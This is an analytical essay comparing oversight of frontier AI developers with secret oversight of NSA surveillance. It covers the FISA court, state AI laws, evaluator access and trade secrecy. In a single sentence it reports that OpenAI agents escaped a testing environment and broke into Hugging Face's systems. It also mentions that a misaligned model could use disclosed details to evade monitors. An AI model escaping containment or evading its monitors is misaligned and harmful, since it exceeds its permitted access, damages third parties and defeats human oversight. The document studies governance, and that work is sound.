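# How overseeing frontier AI developers differs from overseeing intelligence agencies

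## The surveillance precedent and the two kinds of organisation compared

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An intelligence agency is a government body that gathers and analyses secret information. The most relevant here is the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and collects data about them. Both kinds of organisation run technical systems that outsiders cannot easily inspect, and both answer to overseers, meaning the courts, committees, inspectors, regulators or outside evaluators that check them.

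People debating AI regulation often cite secret surveillance as a warning. For seven years, a court and several congressional committees were responsible for overseeing an NSA programme that collected the telephone records of most Americans, and the public learned of it only from a leak. Whether oversight of AI developers is likely to fail in a similar way depends on why oversight of the NSA programme failed.

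### How the United States oversees surveillance

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978. Until then, presidents had approved national security wiretaps on their own authority. The court sits in secret and hears only the government's lawyers. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), a staff lawyer reviews each application for flaws but does not argue the other side, and a judge may question government employees who know the technical details. At that time, the law gave the court no way to invite outsiders to comment before it approved an application.

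This suited the court's original job of approving surveillance of one suspect at a time, much as an ordinary judge approves a search warrant. From 2004 the government also asked it to approve bulk data collection. Former judges told the Board that they were comfortable hearing only one side on an individual suspect, but would decide better on a whole new programme if they heard opposing views. Congress gave the court a panel of outside advisers in 2015.

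The court gets its facts from the same single source. In *Searching for Accountability Under FISA*, Margulies (2021) argues that the court can do its work only if the Justice Department and the FBI supply accurate information. His main recent example is the surveillance of Carter Page, a former aide to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Senior Justice Department lawyers approved a flawed request, and the department's inspector general later laid out the flaws. Inspectors general, whom the Federalist Society describes as the internal audit officers of each federal agency, can work from an agency's own files, while a judge sees what the agency's lawyers choose to put in an application. However, inspectors general usually investigate after the event.

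Four congressional committees do most of the legislative oversight: the House and Senate intelligence committees, and the two appropriations subcommittees that fund the agencies. An article in Just Security, a law and policy journal, counts hundreds of reports, briefings, calls and hearings between them and the agencies each year. The difficulty is the committees' reliance on the agencies, not a lack of contact with them. Mary Sturtevant, then on the staff of the Senate committee, wrote in 1992 that it was "especially reliant on information provided by the very Community we hope to oversee". About a dozen full-time budget staff across both chambers reviewed the work of tens of thousands of people. The Federation of American Scientists' *A Candid Look at the Senate Intelligence Committee* (2013), which reprints her remarks, adds that many committee staff are former intelligence employees.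 They bring expertise and a security clearance, and some may hope to return to the agencies.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board is the newest of these bodies. Its five members are appointed by the President and confirmed by the Senate, and it reviews how counterterrorism programmes affect civil liberties. It can get very good access to information. For the 2014 report, it received classified court opinions, inspector general reports and a demonstration of the telephone records system at the NSA. Its membership has been less reliable. All its seats were vacant from January 2008 to August 2012, and its first full-time chairman took office on 29 May 2013, a week before the telephone records story broke. In January 2025, President Trump removed its three Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

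### The telephone records programme

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NSA began collecting American telephone records in bulk without the surveillance court's involvement, under authorisations that the President renewed every thirty to forty-five days. The records showed the date, time and length of each call and the numbers involved, but not what anyone said. In 2006 the executive branch moved the programme under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI ask the court for business records "relevant" to an investigation.

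In the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's reconstruction, the government argued that terrorists' calls are hidden among billions of others, and that analysts can find them only by tracing chains of contact through a complete archive. It concluded that every record in the archive is relevant, including the large share that has nothing to do with terrorism. The supporting memorandum left out some legal difficulties. A separate statute forbids telephone companies to give customer records to the government except in listed circumstances, which do not include an order under Section 215. Section 215 also provides for records to go to the FBI, but these were going to the NSA.

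No opposing lawyer was present to raise either point. The memorandum is dated 23 May 2006. Judge Malcolm Howard signed a ten-page order the next day without writing an opinion to explain it, and the court then renewed the order about every ninety days. Congress had been debating the renewal of Section 215 that same spring, but the public debate did not cover bulk collection because the programme was classified.

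Howard's order allowed an analyst to search the archive only from a number for which the NSA had found a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to terrorism. The analyst could then follow contacts up to three steps from that number. Senior officials swore to the court that the system worked within these limits.

In January 2009 Justice Department officials learned at an NSA briefing about an "alert list", software that compared incoming telephone records with numbers of interest to analysts. The list held nearly 18,000 numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 had passed the suspicion test. The software dated from the presidential programme, before the court's rules existed, and had run every day since. The NSA explained that it had taken the rules to cover only "archived" data, not records still on their way into the database. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this explanation "strains credulity".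 A wider review soon found a second automated tool that searched the records without the required approval.

The agency's other explanation, which is more relevant to AI, was that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system's architecture. General Keith Alexander, the NSA's director, told the court this in a sworn declaration. The people who ran the system and the people who described it to the judges had been using the same words for different things. The Board later found no evidence of bad faith and attributed the violations to the programme's complexity and scale. If the Board is right, an overseer can have a false picture of a system for more than two years without anyone trying to deceive it.

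Walton's response showed how few options the court had. He wrote that it had to rely heavily on the government to monitor the programme, and that he no longer had confidence in the government's efforts. He still let the collection continue, because the government had repeatedly told the court that the programme was vital to national security. For six months analysts needed the court's permission for each number they searched, before he restored the old arrangement with more detailed rules. When the Board later examined the classified evidence, it could not identify any case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States.

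On 5 June 2013 the *Guardian* published the first article based on classified documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, had disclosed. Within a week, thirteen senators asked the Board to investigate. In August the surveillance court issued its first opinion explaining why the programme was lawful, seven years after approving it. In January 2014 the Board concluded that Section 215 did not provide an adequate legal basis for the programme, and two of its five members added separate statements. A federal appeals court also found the programme unlawful in May 2015, and Congress voted to end bulk collection the following month.

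The two failures in this case came to light differently. The false description of the system surfaced inside the government, through the Justice Department, and the court got it partly corrected while everything stayed secret. The weak reading of the statute survived every internal check and was rejected only after outsiders could read it. Secret oversight did catch one of the two failures, though late, so the case does not prove that it never works.

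### Who oversees frontier AI developers

No single body does for AI developers what the surveillance court does for intelligence agencies. In the United States, most of the binding rules come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 starts the same year, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

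The New York law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must register and publish a safety framework. Every frontier developer must report within 72 hours any "critical safety incident", which includes a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state's public records law does not cover the incident reports (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). How other states would get access to them is unsettled. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) proposes using an existing platform for financial regulators as a secure channel.

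The office that will receive the reports sits in New York's Department of Financial Services and made its first full-time hire in September 2026, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). The state's attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit on 17 November, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026). Both are too new for anyone to know how they will respond when a developer's account looks doubtful.

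The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to American companies that offer their models in Europe. It imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and further duties if their models pose "systemic risk". It also lets the European Commission demand documents and conduct its own evaluations of models. On paper, these powers are stronger than the New York law's reporting rules.

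The American and British governments also run testing bodies. The American one is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the Commerce Department and successor to the AI Safety Institute of 2023. It is nominally independent, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The same wire story, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the* (2026), reports that the centre is tiny, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with its own technical staff, tests models by agreement with developers and has no statutory power to require testing. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research likewise examine what a developer agrees to show them.

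### The case for the analogy

Frontier AI developers resemble intelligence agencies first in how little outsiders can see of their work. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) found "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry, including data acquisition, security practices and testing before release. Different laws protect company secrets and classified information, but the difference may matter little to an overseer who cannot see the test results.

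Technical complexity is a second point of resemblance, though AI may well be the harder case. The NSA's alert list was ordinary software, so engineers could trace what it did and shut it down once somebody asked the right question. A large AI model is trained on enormous amounts of data, and its developers cannot determine its behaviour by reading its code. Bommasani and colleagues note that no rigorous science of AI evaluation exists yet. An honest developer could misdescribe a model to a regulator for much the same reason that the NSA misdescribed its database to the court, and an end-to-end review might not establish how the model behaves.

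Both kinds of overseer also rely on self-reporting. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, observes that a developer may know of an increase in capability long before it tells anyone, and may be using the model internally in the meantime. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects to accepting high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence", and the same objection could be made to the sworn declarations Walton received. Such an information gap also tends to weaken an overseer's resistance over time. Margulies describes how J. Edgar Hoover's FBI used superior information and personal connections to win approval from one attorney general after another. Wills sees a similar danger for AI regulators, who would face companies with more expertise and much higher salaries.

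These are good reasons to take the analogy seriously, but they prove less than they seem to. Wills points out that aviation, nuclear power and drug safety also combine complex systems with regulators who know less than the firms they regulate. Bank supervisors deal with this gap by reading internal documents, interviewing staff at all levels and examining new products before launch. Oversight in these fields has failed, sometimes spectacularly, but nobody concludes from the information gap alone that it must fail as it did with the telephone records programme. An argument that surveillance is the right comparison for AI, and banking or aviation the wrong one, needs a more specific reason.

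### Patrols and alarms

One candidate is the number of people outside the organisation who can notice trouble and report it. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished two ways for Congress to check the executive. In "police-patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's activities on its own initiative to find and deter violations. In "fire-alarm" oversight, it sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions and complain. *Governing in the Absence of Angels*, a later paper on congressional oversight, quotes this definition at length. Below, "patrol oversight" and "alarm oversight" refer to these two methods when used by any overseer, not only Congress.

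McCubbins and Schwartz disputed the charge that Congress neglects oversight. They argued that a legislature that holds few inspections may be relying on complaints from the people affected, which takes less effort. When a farm programme goes wrong, for example, farmers notice and tell their representatives, who don't have to audit anything. The argument depends on there being people who can notice problems and report them.

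Intelligence overseers get little outside support, as the political scientist Amy Zegart shows in *The Roots of Weak Congressional Intelligence Oversight*. Of 25,189 interest groups in a 2008 directory, about 4 per cent dealt with foreign policy of any kind, and secrecy keeps even satellite manufacturers from lobbying openly. Think tanks and interest groups fill gaps in legislators' knowledge in other fields, but Zegart told the political scientist Henry Farrell in an interview that in intelligence "Congress is on its own". War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* makes the same contrast and includes journalists among the outside helpers that intelligence lacks. In the telephone records case, the companies that handed over the data knew about the collection, but Section 215 barred them from telling anyone about the orders they received.

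Congress could have made up for the missing alarms with more patrols, but Zegart's figures suggest that it patrolled less. In 2005 the House intelligence committee held 23 hearings, including secret ones, while the foreign affairs committee held 104. Between 1985 and 2005 the Senate intelligence committee considered an average of six bills a year, against 161 for the banking committee. Opinio Juris' *Eyes on Spies* (2011), a review of her book of that title, reports that only the ethics committee did worse. Zegart admits that hearings and bills are crude measures, because a staff member's phone call or the prospect of a hearing can change what an agency does without appearing in the data. Still, her interviews with more than eighty officials, legislators and staff supported the same conclusion.

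She attributes only part of this to secrecy. Voters rarely reward work on intelligence, so ambitious members avoid it. Only 2 of the 535 members of Congress in 2009 and 2010 had ever worked in an intelligence agency. Term limits moved members off the committees at about the time they had learned the subject. Bob Graham, a former chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, estimated that learning the basics alone took half of an eight-year term.

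AI developers, by contrast, sell much of what they make. Customers, competitors, journalists and academic researchers can probe a released model, and some have strong reasons to publish what they find. This gives AI overseers a source of outside warnings that the NSA's overseers never had. But a model that a company uses only internally has no customers to complain about it, so overseers must rely on their own inspections and on what employees are willing to say.

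### When a lesson carries over

From here on, a "lesson from surveillance" means a failure and its cause. The lesson applies to AI developers only if the same cause is present among them, however similar the two settings are and however bad a repeat of the failure would be.

The telephone records case gives two lessons on which to test this. The first concerns a court that adopted a weak reading of a statute and kept it for seven years, because only one side argued and nobody outside could read its decision. Those conditions are mostly absent from the state AI laws. Anyone can read the RAISE Act and dispute what it requires, although the reports that companies file are confidential. The closest equivalent to secret rules is the voluntary federal framework for testing models. The White House finalised it in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing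 AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September.

In the second, a court relied for more than two years on a false account of a technical system because its only source was an organisation in which no one person understood the whole system. Much of that cause does seem to be present in AI oversight. New York's office will normally learn of an incident from the developer, which decides whether one has occurred, writes the report, and may not fully understand its own model. This lesson probably carries over, though less completely where an overseer can test the model for itself.

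The test depends on correctly diagnosing why a surveillance failure happened, and where diagnoses differ, the lesson remains unsettled. If secrecy explains why Congress oversaw intelligence so poorly, laws that make developers publish their safety frameworks remove a good part of the problem. If Zegart is right that legislators' incentives matter as much, publication helps less, because legislators still need a reason to read the frameworks and act on them.

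A lesson that fails the test removes one reason to expect trouble, but it does not show that AI oversight is sound. AI overseers have tasks that the surveillance court never faced, such as judging whether a model has become capable enough to need extra safeguards, and they could fail at those tasks in ways that have no precedent in the NSA's history.

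## What each organisation can legally keep secret

Under the Freedom of Information Act of 1966, anyone can ask an American federal agency for its records, and the agency needs a legal ground to refuse. Classification gives intelligence agencies such a ground. The act does not cover private companies, so a frontier AI developer can decline to answer questions about its models without giving a reason, unless a law or contract requires it to answer. Trade secret law protects the company against people who take its information, such as a departing engineer, but the company does not need that law to stay silent.

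### Classification and trade secrecy compared

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, contains the main American rules on classification. Only officials authorised by the President, directly or by delegation, may classify new information. They must be able to describe the damage to national security that disclosure could cause. The highest level, Top Secret, is for information whose disclosure could cause "exceptionally grave damage". The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking or avoid embarrassment, although the officials who classify information are mostly the ones who apply this rule.

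A company decides alone what to keep secret. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it and it has economic value because others do not know it. The owner does not have to register it, and a judge examines the claim only if a dispute reaches court. A training method fits this definition well, but an embarrassing safety test result fits less obviously because a rival might gain little from it. Even so, confidentiality contracts can cover most of what an employee or evaluator learns at work.

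To read classified information, a person normally needs a security clearance, a signed non-disclosure agreement and a "need to know" the particular material, though members of Congress and federal judges do not need clearances. The National Security Act requires agencies to keep Congress's two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed". Agencies have sometimes done this poorly, but the requirement gave some outsiders a legal right to know about the telephone records programme while it was secret. At a company, managers decide who sees what, and no committee of Congress has a comparable standing right to be told about a developer's unreleased models.

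The penalties for disclosure differ too. Under the Espionage Act, a person who leaks classified information can face up to ten years in prison on each count, and a good motive is no defence. Someone who reveals a company's secrets is more likely to face dismissal and a lawsuit. Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime with the same ten-year maximum in ordinary cases, but prosecutors must prove that the thief intended someone other than the owner to profit. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people who disclose a trade secret to a government official in confidence, solely to report a suspected breach of the law. An engineer who takes a training method to a competitor faces far more legal risk than one who reports a suspected crime to a regulator.

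The President, the official who classified the information and that official's superiors can all declassify it. When officials classify something, they are supposed to set a date for declassification, usually within ten years and at most 25, though exemptions can keep old records secret for longer. A leak does not end classification, so the NSA documents that newspapers printed in 2013 stayed classified until the government decided otherwise. A trade secret has no expiry date, but its legal protection ends once the information is generally known. A rival may legally work out the same method independently, or by studying a product it bought lawfully, and publish what it found. The owner can also disclose the secret at any time, and customers, investors or staff can press it to do so.

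### What selling a product brings into the open

A developer earns its money by letting the public use its models, so it cannot keep the behaviour of a widely sold model secret. Anyone with an account can ask a released model for help with a dangerous task and publish the answer. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites earlier research in which outsiders used paid access to infer how a model was built, extract training data and train imitations. A developer can forbid some of these uses in its terms of service.

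Goyal and colleagues also tested how much an auditor can learn without seeing inside a model. They trained small neural networks as auditors and varied how many questions each could ask, how much computing capacity it had and how much of the model's internal workings it could see. Extra questions and computing helped more than internal access in measuring whether a model treated two groups differently. But internal access was decisive in catching a developer that passed off the answer to one question as the answer to another. Both tests used small models built for the purpose, so they cannot show how much access an auditor of a frontier model needs. They do suggest that outside testing is weakest when a developer manipulates the evidence, which should be an overseer's main concern.

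A company that sells shares to the American public must disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important, and shareholders can sue if it misleads them. Its filings report revenue, profits or losses, large spending commitments and the main risks to the business. The US government, by contrast, publishes only overall totals for intelligence spending and keeps the NSA's share classified.

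Such filings are a good source for an overseer who wants to know how fast a developer is expanding. But securities law is meant to protect investors, so a company has to disclose a danger to the general public only to the extent that it could hurt the company's business. The company does not have to explain how it trains its models.

### Internal deployment

Customers and investors therefore learn little about training methods, unreleased models or internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company before or without public release. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines the relevant models as those that perform "privileged tasks" inside the company, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining the infrastructure used to build new models. Earlier definitions covered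 only models that nobody outside the company could use, so they excluded a public model that also rewrites its developer's training code.

California's SB 53 already requires developers to send the state quarterly summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a description of how a model has been used, including in developing other models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies what information the developer must give.

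They propose disclosures in four categories:

- **Capabilities:** scores on tests of AI research skill, and the share of internal computing that goes to running these models.
- **Usage:** the tasks the models perform, whether they work without human steering for seconds or for days, and how many of the changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
- **Safety mitigations:** the safeguards in place, and whether the developer has tried to get a model past its own monitors.
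- **Governance:** which uses the company prohibits, and roughly how many employees have access.

Developers would report test scores with each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

Such details could show competitors how a company is using its computing power, and could help attackers, or a misaligned model, evade the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues therefore propose giving the public general or delayed summaries and sending the sensitive parts to regulators and trusted outsiders in confidence. They concede that this does not help a company that fears the regulator's own judgement, but reply that developers benefit from finding problems early. That argument is persuasive for a fault the developer wants to fix, but less so for a practice that speeds up research and that a regulator might stop, such as letting models change training code without human review.

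### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

Confidential access informs the public only if the people who get it can report what they found. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access to non-public information. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes his admission that, in Anthropic's own reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later OpenAI promised embedded evaluators "editorial independence".

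Both companies privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight*, 2026). The companies feared that evaluators would carry proprietary information to rivals. The measures discussed included having company employees watch embedded evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Another person told Reuters that information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

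The fear of leaks has some basis, because an evaluator that works with several competitors is an attractive target. In *Update on Security at METR*, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to public models in March. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had mistakenly left exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses.

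*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters account that Anthropic and OpenAI both disputed in part. Reuters' sources said both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published until at least 5 October, with Anthropic's position apparently shifting by 8 October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but that it kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators may tell readers when it has made large cuts.

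On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for not publishing everything: some information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the six METR employees working at Anthropic could publish their conclusions without a company veto. But Anthropic kept the authority to require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

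METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to reveal that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

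In the same episode, the public version of Anthropic's August risk report acknowledged a large speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below 2, and that Anthropic acknowledged there that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but said the models had plausibly already crossed an early warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but only someone with the private version could see how close the judgement was.

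Stronger publication rights do not necessarily mean fewer redactions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) for METR under older terms that let Anthropic veto the review or redact any part of it, but Anthropic redacted nothing. The three had seen only the company's internal risk report, whereas the November team also had extensive other non-public data, which presumably included much more that Anthropic wanted to protect. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how open a company has been.

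A published verdict is also hard to check without the evidence behind it. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that if evaluators publish only their overall judgement, outsiders cannot tell a rigorous evaluator from a lenient one. She accepts that intellectual property will require some redactions. She adds that developers learn about each other's safety practices mainly from published work, because sharing details privately with competitors is socially and legally difficult. This conflicts with Anthropic's reason for redacting, since evidence detailed enough for a rival to learn from may also help it move faster.

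### When no law compels access

All these negotiations took place because the developers had agreed to admit evaluators. Britain's AI Security Institute also depends on developers' goodwill. Ruberry (2026) reported on 9 September, in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to the institute. This raised fears in Britain that only the US government would review frontier AI.

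Later that month, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released two new models. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to withhold these models from the British testers until American authorities had examined them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that a senior US official explained the request to Politico by saying "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had answered Kelly's questions when the article appeared. If the official described the policy correctly, it may also explain the earlier refusal. The obstacle would then have been the US government's wishes more than any trade secret, but the institute had no legal power to overcome either.

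Even a serious incident does not guarantee outsiders much access. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Goyal and colleagues recount that the only external investigation consisted of three researchers working at OpenAI's offices for six days. The researchers had seven questions agreed in advance and could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. The breach did not trigger SB 53's reporting duty because the law defines a critical safety incident too narrowly.

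*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes making deeper access routine. Auditors would examine model internals, training processes and records of company decisions, and would interview staff. A few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Boards, executives and sometimes regulators would receive the full report, while the public would get a summary or redacted version. The paper grades audits on four levels, with auditors taking less on trust at each higher level. At the highest level, they could rule out serious deception by the company. The best current practice reaches only the lowest level, and the top two are not yet feasible.

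This would work like a system of security clearances, in which a few vetted people see the secrets and everyone else relies on their conclusions. It could reproduce the surveillance court's problem, which is that outsiders cannot check the reasoning. It also matters who pays the evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators, and has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a body that audits the auditors.

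A trade secret blocks an overseer who has no power to compel access about as effectively as a state secret does. In one respect it is a stronger barrier. Intelligence committees have a statutory right to information about secret programmes, even if agencies respect that right poorly, whereas a company can refuse such an overseer without even showing that the information is a trade secret.

A trade secret gives much less protection against a legislature than classification does. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court recognised a pesticide maker's trade secrets as property, but held that Congress could require the company to submit safety data as a condition of selling its products. It also held that Congress could let the government disclose that data later if the company had known those terms when it submitted the data. Congress would find it harder to require the disclosure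 of classified files, because the President's control over them rests partly on the Constitution.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed federal legislation covering testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. Such a law could give regulators access to developers' information without making all of it public. Federal officials who disclose trade secrets without legal authority already commit a crime, and drug regulators routinely read confidential manufacturing data that they never publish.

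## Lawsuits and what they bring to light

A person who sues an AI developer can sometimes obtain documents that the developer would never show an outside evaluator, because a judge can order the company to produce them and punish it if it refuses. Lawsuits against intelligence agencies seldom reach the point where a judge orders the agency to produce documents.

To sue in a US federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, which means a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. The defendant usually responds with a motion to dismiss. The judge then assumes that the plaintiff's plausible factual claims are true and decides whether they amount to a breach of the law. If the case survives, it moves to discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Most cases then settle or end with a judge's ruling, and a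 few go to trial. A plaintiff who wins usually gets money or an order requiring the defendant to do something or stop doing it.

### Clapper and the need to prove an injury

In 2008 Congress added Section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It lets the government collect the calls and emails of foreigners abroad without showing a judge evidence against each one. It is separate from Section 215, which the NSA used to collect telephone records. A group of lawyers, journalists and human rights organisations sued on the day Section 702 became law. Their work involved talking to people abroad whom the government was likely to watch, such as former detainees and relatives of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. They argued that the government would probably collect some of these conversations and asked the courts to strike down the law.

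The plaintiffs who challenged Section 702 surveillance in *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) lost by five votes to four in the US Supreme Court. Justice Samuel Alito wrote for the majority that a threatened injury gives a person standing only if it is "certainly impending". The plaintiffs would be injured only if the government targeted one of their contacts, chose Section 702 over its other powers, got the surveillance court's approval, succeeded in intercepting the contact's messages, and caught a conversation with one of the plaintiffs. They had no evidence of even the first step, because the government keeps its targets secret. They also pointed to the trouble and expense of avoiding surveillance, such as travelling to meet people in person. Alito replied that people cannot create standing by going to trouble or expense to avoid a harm that may never come.

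Alito also rejected a suggestion, made at the hearing, that the government could tell a judge in private whether it was intercepting the plaintiffs' communications. He wrote that it was up to the plaintiffs to prove standing, and that a terrorist could use such a procedure to learn whether he was under surveillance, by suing and seeing whether the judge dismissed the case. The danger is real, but plaintiffs are left having to prove a fact that only the government knows and that it need not disclose.

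Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the four dissenters, thought interception very likely. The plaintiffs had exactly the kind of conversations that Section 702 covers, and the government had strong reasons and the technical means to listen. One lawyer said it had already intercepted some 10,000 calls and 20,000 emails involving a single client. The surveillance court was unlikely to refuse permission. In 2011 it approved all 1,674 applications that the government did not withdraw, 30 of them with changes. Breyer argued that courts had never required certainty of harm. He asked whether a judge would turn away homeowners threatened by unlawful dam-building because the risk of a flood was only 60 per cent, rather than 90.

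Breyer's argument about the likelihood of interception is stronger, since Alito gave little reason to think it was unlikely. But Alito also relied on the principle that courts should be especially strict about standing when someone asks them to overrule Congress or the President, and he noted how often courts had turned away suits about intelligence. That concern does not arise when the defendant is a private company.

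Alito added that courts could still review Section 702, because the government must notify people before using evidence from Section 702 surveillance against them. But prosecutors had not been telling defendants when evidence came from this surveillance, and the Justice Department did not change that practice until later that year.

A leak provided the proof needed to challenge the telephone records programme in court. In June 2013 the *Guardian* published a secret order requiring part of Verizon, a telephone company, to hand over its call records. The American Civil Liberties Union was a Verizon customer, so it could show that the government had its records. It sued within a week, and its case led to the 2015 appeals court ruling that the programme was unlawful.

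### Wikimedia and the state secrets privilege

The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, sued over Upstream, a form of Section 702 surveillance in which telecommunications companies help the NSA search traffic on the internet's main cables for identifiers such as a target's email address. Wikimedia tried to prove from public facts that the NSA was intercepting its communications. It argued that its traffic is heavy enough to cross every cable linking the United States to the rest of the world, that the NSA monitors at least one of those cables, and that the NSA must copy and examine all the text traffic on that cable to find its targets' messages.

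In 2017 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that Wikimedia's central claims against the NSA could survive a motion to dismiss. According to Justia's summary, *Wikimedia Foundation v. NSA/CSS*, the judges held that these claims were not speculative in the way the claims in *Clapper* had been. Eight other organisations had sued alongside Wikimedia, arguing that the NSA must be collecting nearly all text communications entering or leaving the country. The court dismissed their claims because they had not offered enough facts to support that argument.

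Wikimedia's case then reached discovery, where the government invoked the state secrets privilege, its power to keep evidence out of a lawsuit on national security grounds. The modern privilege comes from *United States v. Reynolds* (1953). Three civilians had died when a bomber testing secret equipment crashed, and their widows wanted the Air Force's accident report. The Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold it. When the government declassified the report decades later, it described maintenance failures but contained no details of the secret equipment.

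The Fourth Circuit's *Wikimedia Foundation v. National Security Agency/Central Security Service* (2021) sets out the rules for using the state secrets privilege. The head of the department that controls the information must claim the privilege after personally considering the matter. The judge then decides whether there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. If there is, the information is protected no matter how much the plaintiff needs it. The case can continue only if both sides can argue it fairly without the secret material and without an unjustifiable risk of exposing it.

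By then Wikimedia had good evidence. The Director of National Intelligence had confirmed that the NSA monitored at least one circuit carrying international internet traffic. The government's expert witness, who had no inside knowledge of Upstream, could say only that the NSA could "in theory" avoid copying Wikimedia's communications. Two of the three judges held that Wikimedia had enough evidence of standing to continue.

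The court ended the case anyway. Judge Albert Diaz reasoned that the government could answer Wikimedia's claim only by revealing how and where Upstream works, and that a trial in which one side could not present its evidence would be unfair. A judge could not review the secret evidence privately either, because the privilege removes it from the case. Judge Diana Motz objected that the government could now end a suit with minimal scrutiny by offering "far-fetched hypotheticals" as its defence. Diaz replied that the defences were hypothetical only because the real ones were secret. The third judge would have dismissed the case for lack of standing, so only Diaz held that the privilege required dismissal. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

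In 2008, Congress gave immunity to the telephone companies that had helped the NSA after 2001, so suing them was not a way around this.

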